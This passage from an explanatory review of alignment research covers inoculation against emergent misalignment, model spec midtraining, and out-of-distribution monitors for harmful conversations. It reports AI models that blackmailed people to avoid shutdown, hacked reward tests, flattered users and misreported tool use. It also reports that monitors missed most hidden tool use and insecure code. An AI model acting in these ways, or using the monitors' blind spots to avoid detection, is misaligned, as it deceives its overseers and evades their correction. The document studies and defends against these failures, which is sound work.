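The test with harmful advice in French from the previous section is an example of this. Riché and colleagues started with a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4.1 translate the answers into French. They then took 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, and had another model rewrite the answers to be badly misaligned. They trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on the rewritten conversations, froze it, and trained a second adapter on the French advice.

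They then removed the first adapter and asked the model 48 questions unrelated to extreme sports, ten times each. The plain and gated versions reduced misaligned answers more than inoculation prompting did, and the model spoke French about as often. The complementary version did about as well as inoculation prompting.

### How the methods compare

The French test was one of nine setups across five model families. In each, Riché and colleagues measured one wanted and one unwanted trait on inputs unlike the training data. They scaled the scores so that the model before fine-tuning got 0 on both traits. A score of 1 on the wanted trait matched a model trained on clean data, and a score of 1 on the unwanted trait matched a model trained on the mixed data with no protection. The ideal method would score 1 on the wanted trait and 0 on the unwanted one.

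On average, plain inoculation adapters suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The complementary version kept about as much of the wanted trait as unprotected fine-tuning and suppressed the unwanted one about as well as preventative steering. Concept ablation gave a worse trade-off than these methods, and the divergence penalty gave the worst.

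This ranking may not hold in other setups, because the confidence intervals were very wide and results varied greatly between the nine setups tested. Riché and colleagues were also comparing their own method with other people's, although they gave the other methods some advantages. In the four emergent misalignment setups, they reported the best of three prompts for inoculation prompting and for steering. They made only one version of each trait dataset for the adapters.

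The clearest advantage of the adapters is with traits that no prompt can bring out. Riché and colleagues tested three:

- **A new skill.** The training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8, and so on, so that "oui" becomes "vcr". The model was supposed to learn French but not the cipher.
- **A trait the model refuses to show.** The answers contained hate speech in capital letters, and a safety-trained model will not write hate speech when asked.
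- **A trait in a base model.** The answers were sycophantic and in capitals, but the model followed instructions unreliably.

Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods here, while preventative steering worked in two of the three cases. All three kinds of adapter suppressed the cipher and the hate speech. They also partly reduced sycophancy in the base model, which no other method did. In the cipher test, the models learned some French even though the training answers contained no unencoded French words.

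### Examples of the trait can come from anywhere

For a developer without target data, the most useful result concerns the examples for the first adapter. In all nine setups, they came from a different source than the task data. In six of them, Riché and colleagues also trained a matched adapter on the same user messages as the task, with answers rewritten to show only the unwanted trait. They measured suppression as

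(*U*₁ − *U*) / (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

where *U*₀ is the rate of the unwanted trait before fine-tuning, *U*₁ is the rate after unprotected fine-tuning, and *U* is the rate with the adapter. If fine-tuning raises a trait from 0% to 40% and the adapter limits it to 10%, for example, suppression is 0.75. The matched adapters did not suppress the trait significantly more than the unmatched ones.

The adapter has to carry the unwanted trait, but the examples of that trait do not have to resemble the task. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same results as no protection. An adapter for an unrelated trait helped in several setups, but much less than one for the unwanted trait.

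Riché and colleagues tested only broad unrelated datasets, so their results do not show that any examples will work. In the French test, general chat may even have been closer to the test questions than the extreme-sports data were. But a developer can collect general chat without knowing anything about the target, so it is still a practical option.

### Reinforcement learning and pretraining

The experiments described so far used supervised training, in which the model imitates fixed replies. The largest test used reinforcement learning at Anthropic. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training.

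Independent attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which made exploiting the tests an easy way to get a reward. Models that learned to exploit them became more misaligned in general. Models trained with a prompt that said reward hacking was acceptable still learned to hack, but were about as well aligned as models that never had. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested in 2026.

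Jose and Stastny also tried supplying this framing before reinforcement learning instead of during it, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers to questions endorsed this view, but after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents.

Inoculation therefore limits how far reward hacking spreads into other behaviour, but does little to reduce the hacking itself. Kohonen, who co-wrote the adapter paper, argues that developers should not use it to reduce hacking. An instruction that permits hacking can also lead a model to try hacks it would not otherwise have found.

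Inoculation also seems to combine well with other safety training. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested two 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on data chosen to encourage good behaviour, along with one ordinary model. After fine-tuning, between 6.6% and 7.3% of the three models' answers were misaligned. A strong inoculation prompt reduced this to between 0.2% and 0.3%, with or without the special pretraining.

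### Suppressing a trait is different from learning the right behaviour

These methods weaken an unwanted trait but do not specify what should replace it. This may not matter much for insecure code, because a model that stops giving malicious answers to general questions can answer as it did before. Sycophancy is harder because when a user proposes a wrong answer, the model needs to reject it and give the right one.

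*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested this with questions about greatest common divisors, using 16 instructions in two positions. Instructions placed after the user's message reduced agreement with wrong answers by an average of 20.9 percentage points, and one reduced it by 55.3. But in every condition, fewer than 0.6% of replies corrected the user. Instead, the models refused, gave no usable answer, or said they disagreed and then repeated the user's mistake. Wichers and colleagues had reported less sycophancy on a similar task, but they measured how often the model confirmed a wrong answer, so a refusal counted as a success.

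Training examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one can help. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues used datasets in which 5% of the examples were clean in this way. They gave the clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts instead of the inoculation prompt, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. Across six setups, this kept more of the wanted trait on average than adding the inoculation prompt to every example. It also led to less emergent misalignment in all three setups with harmful advice.

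The developer must be able to recognise the clean examples, though not all of them. Treating a bad example as clean made the unwanted trait noticeably more common, while adding the inoculation prompt to a clean example did little harm, so inoculating is safer when the developer is unsure whether an example is clean.

### How precisely the developer must name the trait

The published results seem to disagree about how much the developer has to know. In reinforcement learning, a general statement that reward hacking is acceptable has been enough. In supervised training, *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (Jose, 2026) found that such statements failed on realistic reward hacks, which looked like honest but lazy attempts at a solution. A simple request to hack left the resulting misalignment largely unchanged. The only instruction that worked was adapted from the prompt used to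 generate the data, and included a long description of the hacks and a worked example.

This difference plausibly comes from the source of the replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies with the instruction in place, so when it hacks, the instruction is probably the cause. Rewarding the hack then strengthens the link between the two, and the hack becomes less likely without the instruction. In supervised training, the replies come from elsewhere and may contain things the instruction does not cover. If a reply both hacks a test and insults the user, an instruction to hack does not account for the insult, and the model may learn to be insulting.

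But the contrast is less sharp than it looks. In Jose and Stastny's reinforcement learning experiments, which followed those at Anthropic, the prompts also hinted at the particular hacks available, so the model had a fairly exact description of the misbehaviour as well as the general permission. Tan and colleagues' "malicious, evil assistant" prompt worked on three supervised datasets without mentioning code or music. Jose's long instruction may also have worked partly by making the model learn less of everything, as one reader of his note objected.

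These results probably mean that a short description is enough if it makes the model expect most of what is wrong with the training replies. "Malicious" is enough for insecure code, but "reward hacking" may not be enough for code that only looks careless. Small differences in wording can matter, since Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice worked better against insecure code than prompts that mentioned only evil.

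A developer can test the instruction before fine-tuning by checking whether it makes the original model produce replies like those in the training data. This test requires no data from the target distribution, but it does not show whether a different prompt could bring the trait back after fine-tuning, which a later section examines.

Inoculation is harder when nobody has noticed the trait in the data. Naming a few suspected traits as a precaution may do little harm to performance, since Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss on the main task when they inoculated against behaviour that the data did not contain. But it may also protect less. When Grant and colleagues chose at random among three prompts for the same trait, sycophancy fell from 94.1 to 41.1 on their scale, whereas it fell to an average of 5.6 when they used a single prompt throughout. Spreading a long list of suspected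 traits over the training examples could weaken the protection against each of them in the same way.

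## Teaching the intended behaviour and the reasons for it

Suppressing an unwanted trait does not teach a model what it should do instead. Developers usually know how they want the model to behave, even if they cannot foresee the situations it will meet. For example, a company that sells an assistant knows that the assistant should never blackmail anyone, although nobody can list every situation in which blackmail would be possible. One view is that developers should therefore describe the intended behaviour to the model and explain the reasons for it.

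Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers increasingly publish model specs, documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for its Claude models.

The standard way to teach a model a spec is to fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec. But these conversations usually fit several different principles. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the model be told which principle is intended before it sees the examples.

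### Model spec midtraining

Midtraining is training on documents after pretraining and before training on conversations or tasks. Model spec midtraining has four steps:

1. Write a spec that sets out the intended behaviour and, preferably, the reasons for it.
2. Have a language model write a large and varied collection of documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train the pretrained model on these documents.
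4. Fine-tune it on conversations in which the assistant follows the spec.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with cheese. Their fine-tuning data expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability, like American things, or just prefer the taste. They wrote one spec that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on American values. They midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

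The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning data were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed weaker versions of these values.

A more realistic experiment tested for agentic misalignment, which means harmful actions that a model takes to protect itself or its goals while working as an agent. In the test, the model handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The spec discussed why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning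 data were single questions and answers, with no tools or email.

Li and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning alone on answers that included written reasoning about the spec. That fine-tuning is based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, an existing method that trains models to reason about a spec before they answer. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) later retested the released models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

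| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The improvement on Qwen2.5 is very large and held up in the retest. On Qwen3, midtraining added only three percentage points to the effect of fine-tuning in the retest.

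More fine-tuning examples can also reduce the advantage of midtraining. Li and colleagues kept the midtraining data at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Midtraining helped at every size, and models without it needed 10 to 60 times as many examples to do equally well. But with the largest datasets and written reasoning, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misalignment with or without midtraining. Either the midtraining documents stop mattering once there are enough examples, or the test was too easy to show a difference.

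The cheese result has been harder to repeat. Baines and colleagues tried it on six models, with some reconstructed data, and asked whether documents and examples do more together than the sum of their separate effects. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, they calculated

T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model picks the cheaper item 40% of the time without the examples or the documents, 45% with only the examples, 50% with only the documents and 70% with both. If the two effects simply added together, the rate with both would be 55%, so combining them contributes another 15 points. In the experiment, this extra contribution was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The documents often changed a model's values, but frequently did so whether or not the model had learned anything about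 cheese.

### Rules compared with reasons

A spec can consist mainly of rules or mainly of explanations. Some people favour explanations because they expect a model that understands a rule's purpose to work out the right behaviour in a new situation. Others worry that values are too vague to constrain a model, and would rather write explicit rules for more situations.

Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third instead added many subrules, with about the same total length as those explanations. Both longer specs reduced misalignment compared with the rules alone.

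The explanations had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which the model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. With the bare rules, this happened in 20% of cases on Qwen2.5. Subrules reduced it to 12% and explanations to 2%. On Qwen3 the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is modest support for explanations, from one kind of test. Explanations are also attractive to a developer without target data because nobody has to think of the relevant subrule in advance.

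A model also needs to learn when a principle does not apply. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Every training example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The examples contained too few situations where it should just answer. The most successful description of the desired traits included advice on how to balance them and when not to follow them, although the team did not test the effect of this advice separately.

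### When the examples are incomplete or conflict with the documents

Baines and colleagues built an artificial task to test how much documents can make up for flawed examples. In it, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the two principles led to the same choice.

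When the principles disagreed, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model maximised profit 92% of the time. This is a cleaner demonstration of the cheese result. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

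The documents also did not reliably teach rules that the examples never showed. In another experiment, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two by 34 percentage points in GLM-4.5-Air, to 53%, but by only 11 points in a smaller Gemma model, to 37%. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without working through any cases.

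In a second setting, an invented programming language, fine-tuning even made the model less likely to use rules that the examples left out. GLM-4.5-Air used these rules in 75% of suitable problems after midtraining, but in only 50% after fine-tuning on code that showed the language's other rules. Presumably the model treated their absence as evidence about how to write the language.

Conflicting examples did less damage in the agentic misalignment test. When 2% of the fine-tuning answers contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time with midtraining and 65% without it. With 20% contradictory answers, the midtrained model returned to its original rate of 67%.

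The associations a model already has may also affect how well midtraining works. Jose and Stastny, whose documents failed to stop emergent misalignment from reward hacking, ran a second experiment in which the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions. Models that then learned to hack adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character. If so, midtraining should work best on questions where the model has no strong leaning from pretraining.

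### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic tested similar ideas on its own models. In 2025 it had reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

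Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant never took the unethical option. This reduced misalignment from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to act openly, and deleted the instruction before training. These answers discussed the ethical considerations instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on them reduced misalignment to about 3%, and to about 1% when the dataset grew from roughly 30 million to 85 million tokens.

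Another dataset was much less like the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later Claude models in situations very unlike those scenarios.

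Kutasov and colleagues made the advice data as follows:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, invent a situation in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message, then review and improve it.
4. Generate an answer, with an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
5. Have Claude compare the conversation with the relevant section and rewrite the answer to match it better.

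The misalignment rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error, when the step that improves the user's message was left out, and 19% when the final rewriting was left out. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the quality of the answers. However, rewriting could change an answer's advice as well as its explanation, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. The researchers also used the blackmail tests to compare many versions of their data, which gradually makes a test less independent.

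Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories narrated the characters' reasoning and showed them setting boundaries or staying calm in hard conversations, but were not about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmlessness.

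### OpenAI's negative result

In March 2026, two months before Anthropic's post, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported much less encouraging results. Its documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AIs that behave badly.

Tice and colleagues wrote 2,671 questions in which an AI must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. For each question, they generated thousands of stories, articles and other documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose one of the two. A 6.9-billion-parameter model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time after ordinary pretraining, and 9% of the time when about 1% of its training text showed AIs making the aligned choice. On separate questions with no matching documents, the rate fell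 from 40% to 6%, though these questions had the same format and covered the same kinds of risk.

OpenAI took a model the size of its o4-mini that had finished ordinary pretraining, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AIs and another on the same amount about misaligned AIs. A third copy received neither set of documents. All three then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

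On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models came out in the expected order, although the differences were small. The pattern broke down in more realistic tests:

- **Chat:** The aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores on five of seven tests. The aligned documents gave better results on blackmail, but worse results on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both models did at least as well as the copy without extra documents on every test.
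- **Agents:** In tests of secret rule-breaking and of cheating on impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

Surprisingly, training on documents about misaligned AIs improves a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document might make alignment more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning.

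### What could explain the clash

The two companies' experiments differed in several ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the documents | Claude's constitution and character, with stories about admirable AIs | AIs choosing an aligned or misaligned action in particular scenarios |
| Fine-tuning after the documents | General chat and agent data with a little safety data, or data focused on good behaviour | Reasoning data, with no safety training |
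| Reinforcement learning | Tasks that rewarded harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and question answering |
| Comparison | Models without the documents | A model without the documents, and one with documents of the opposite kind |

The most important difference is probably the training that followed the documents. Midtraining is supposed to influence what a model learns from examples of good behaviour, but OpenAI deliberately provided no examples so that it could measure the effect of the documents alone. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, midtraining without examples produced much worse results than midtraining with them. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also continued to reward the behaviour that its documents described, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions.

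The ship-dispatch experiments support this explanation. Baines and colleagues found that the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points in a Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In a version with reasoning, the model often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

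The documents' content may also help explain the conflicting results, since a general account of a character can apply to more situations than a story about one decision. The presence or absence of reasons cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's documents did explain why the AI had rejected the alternative. The amount of text is also unlikely to explain the conflict, because Kutasov and colleagues saw a significant reduction with only 14 million tokens of stories.

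OpenAI also suggests adding the documents earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of a small model's pretraining documents. The model made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when the reflections appeared throughout pretraining, but not when they were added only at the end. Adding them at the end was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks. Timing cannot explain the disagreement between the companies, because both added their documents after ordinary pretraining. The paper also found that the benefits shrank when the conversations used for later training did not match the character in the reflections, which is more relevant to the disagreement.

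The two sets of results also overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic's main result for documents concerns blackmail, one of the tests on which OpenAI's aligned documents helped. But both of OpenAI's midtrained models did substantially better on that test than the copy without documents. Anthropic reported no comparison with documents of the opposite kind, so some of its improvement could come from training on documents about AI ethics, whatever they recommended. The cheese and ship-dispatch experiments did compare opposing documents, and the content clearly affected the results.

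Details of execution could also account for some of the difference. Google DeepMind's team got no positive result from midtraining for many weeks and often damaged the model's general abilities. Their early models could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Midtraining eventually helped on most of four safety tests that differed from the training data, while fine-tuning on chat examples helped on all four. The team thinks it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of one already trained for chat, and to plan which trait each document would show, how and why. The most direct test would be to put Anthropic's kind of documents through OpenAI's training.

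### Rewarding beneficial traits

In June 2026, OpenAI published better results from an approach that used no midtraining documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations came from 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, and each had its own list of what a good answer should do and avoid, which determined the reward.

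This model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model that received the same amount of ordinary training, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

How impressive this is depends on how much the evaluations differed from the training data. They came from other sources and used different tasks and grading methods. But training a model to be truthful in conversations about medicine or law is at least related to testing whether it deceives people elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that some evaluations may depend on the same tendencies as the trained traits. Across a range of OpenAI's models, scores on the trait conversations correlated at 0.84 with scores on a public test of deception, compared with an average of 0.25 for alignment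 evaluations in general. The average improvement was also smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that used data from real deployment.

A stricter experiment used only conversations about health for the 5%. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. On impossible coding problems, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. None of the health conversations involved coding tests, so this result is the best evidence that the training changed something general.

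Some of the improvement came with greater caution. The model trained on all the fields refused, at least partly, 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it still did better than the ordinary model on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

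To find out whether the conversations or the rewards were responsible, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the original training improved results on seven. Similarly, in Anthropic's rewriting experiment, training on the same user questions did little good until Claude improved the answers. In both cases, careful judgement of what counted as a good answer mattered more than the choice of situations. This is encouraging because a developer can set the standard for a good answer without knowing which situations the model will face.

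## Detecting unfamiliar inputs instead of generalising to them

All the approaches so far try to make a model behave well on inputs nobody has seen. Some shifts will probably cause failures however the model is trained, and the developer cannot know in advance which ones. A more modest aim is to detect when an input is unlike the training data, then block the reply or pass the conversation to a person or a more careful system. This doesn't require the developer to know the right response to the unfamiliar input.

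An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. Developers can build one from training data alone, which makes it attractive when they have no target data.

### Why a guard model may not be enough

Many companies already monitor their models with guard models. But a guard model learns from labelled examples of safe and unsafe conversations, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs just like the model it monitors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models. The one with the highest overall accuracy correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets, but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts. Young suspects that some of the public prompts were in the guard models' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many were harmful requests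 disguised as research or business, and all but ten called for a refusal.

A developer who reviews only a guard model's low-confidence cases can miss errors it makes with high confidence. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested a toxicity classifier that reads embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text, and shifted those embeddings by increasing amounts. At the largest shift, accuracy fell to 51.7%, about as good as guessing, but average confidence only fell from 85% to 73%. When the classifier reported 90% confidence, it was right 56% of the time.

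### Measuring unfamiliarity

One kind of OOD detector uses perplexity. The developer trains a language model on safe conversations, then measures how badly it predicts a new one. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) · Σᵢ log p(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)]

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, for example, the perplexity is 10. A higher value means the text is less like the safe conversations.

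Another kind uses the model's internal activations. The developer runs the model on safe training conversations, records the activations *h* at one layer, and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation *x* is then

d(*x*) = √[(*h*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ)]

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A conversation 3 units from the mean on the first feature has a distance of 3, while one 10 units from the mean on the second has a distance of 1.

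Neither measure says anything about harm, so *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* combines them with a guard model:

combined score = guard score + λ · OOD score

The developer has no unfamiliar failures on which to tune λ, so the researchers tuned it on familiar conversations. They measured recall, the share of harmful conversations that a monitor flags, and chose the largest λ that did not reduce it when the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. This gives the OOD score as much influence as possible without making the monitor worse at catching familiar harmful conversations. If λ were 0.1, a conversation with a Mahalanobis distance of 90 would get 3 more points than one with a distance of 60. That could be enough to flag a conversation that the guard model alone would have passed.

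### The MOOD benchmark

The same researchers introduced the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark in May 2026. Existing guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because their developers trained them on very large safety datasets. Even if someone found a new kind of failure, developers would soon add it to the next model's training data.

The researchers therefore trained their own monitors on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They used a language model to check that the data contained almost no examples of these. The monitors' pretraining data probably included descriptions of such failures, but the researchers argue that guard models mostly learn what counts as unsafe from later training.

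The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Failure | What the assistant does | Guard model | Guard model with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request hidden by a trick, such as a code | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Tool deception | Invents a tool, or says that a failed action succeeded | 0.6% | 0.7% |
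| Hidden tool use | Secretly uses a tool, for instance to send out private data | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Reveals a hidden harmful aim in its reasoning | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of being truthful | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | Steers the user towards harmful actions | 82.7% | 89.7% |

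The reported average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. This average includes familiar harmful conversations, of which both monitors caught about 91%. For the seven unfamiliar failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

Both monitors missed nearly all of the tool deception, hidden tool use and insecure code. Perplexity helps when many words are unusual, as in a flattering reply. A false claim about a tool takes up only a few words, so it hardly affects the average perplexity of the whole conversation. Adding only the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model worked slightly better here, but caught only 8.5% of hidden tool use and 1.8% of insecure code.

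Two other methods did worse than the single guard model. Taking the highest score from five guard models gave an average recall of 37.1%, because their scores were highly correlated. Asking an instruction-following model to rate how well each conversation followed a set of principles gave 18.2%.

OOD detection can be a less compute-intensive alternative to a larger guard model. A monitor based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached an average recall of 36.7% with both OOD scores, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them. But on Gemma 2 27B, adding both scores only raised recall from 40.4% to 40.8%. The researchers suspect they used poor training settings for that model.

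### Would more varied training data be enough?

As an earlier section mentioned, more varied training data reliably improved only the detection of scheming. This conclusion comes from a comparison meant to separate the effect of variety from the effect of similarity between failures. For each kind of failure, MOOD compares one guard model that had the other six kinds added to its training data with six guard models that each had only one of those kinds added. The six models count as catching a conversation if any of them flags it. If the model trained on all six kinds does better, the variety itself must have helped.

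On Gemma 2 9B, the single model caught 81.6% of scheming, compared with 58.4% for the six models together. It also caught more hidden tool use (40.7% compared with 23.5%) but fewer jailbreaks (61.2% compared with 68.6%). The other four results differed by less than three points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, because six models that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%.

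A developer will probably care more about the improvement over the original guard model. Averaged over the seven failures, adding the other six kinds to the training data raised recall from 31.3% to 51.8%, a much larger gain than the OOD scores gave. Some of this gain arises because some of the failures are similar, such as the two kinds of deception about tools, and a truly unforeseen failure may not resemble anything in the training data. Even with the added data, the guard model caught only 1.9% of insecure code. Still, these results suggest that a developer should collect as many kinds of failure as possible before relying on an OOD detector to catch the rest.

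### Why distance can miss unfamiliar inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem lies in the classifier's features, not just the choice of score. A classifier learns features that distinguish its training classes, and these may not distinguish the training data from other inputs. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

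They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher OOD score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On the dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

Even when some features separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the distance also includes many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues raised AUROC by more than 0.1 on average across four image networks by restricting the distance to the most useful features. But they needed unfamiliar images to find those features, and the best features for one set of images made detection worse on others, so a developer without target data cannot tell which features to use.

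The activations in MOOD show a similar pattern. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near that line, so adding the distance improved recall relatively little. Tool deception and insecure code lay further from the line and had larger relative gains, though their recall was close to zero before the distance was added.

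### Harmless inputs can be unfamiliar too

The main drawback of OOD detection is false alarms. MOOD tested monitors on 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, a language absent from their training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. The 1% false positive rate applied only to conversations like those in training.

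When the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to calculate the mean and covariance, the rate fell to 7.6%, while recall on harmful conversations stayed at 44.8%. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the inputs are harmless. But those 20 conversations are information about the target distribution. A developer without target data would have to anticipate Swahili and every other harmless novelty. After release, reviewers could collect examples from flagged conversations, but until they did, nearly every Swahili speaker would trigger an alarm.

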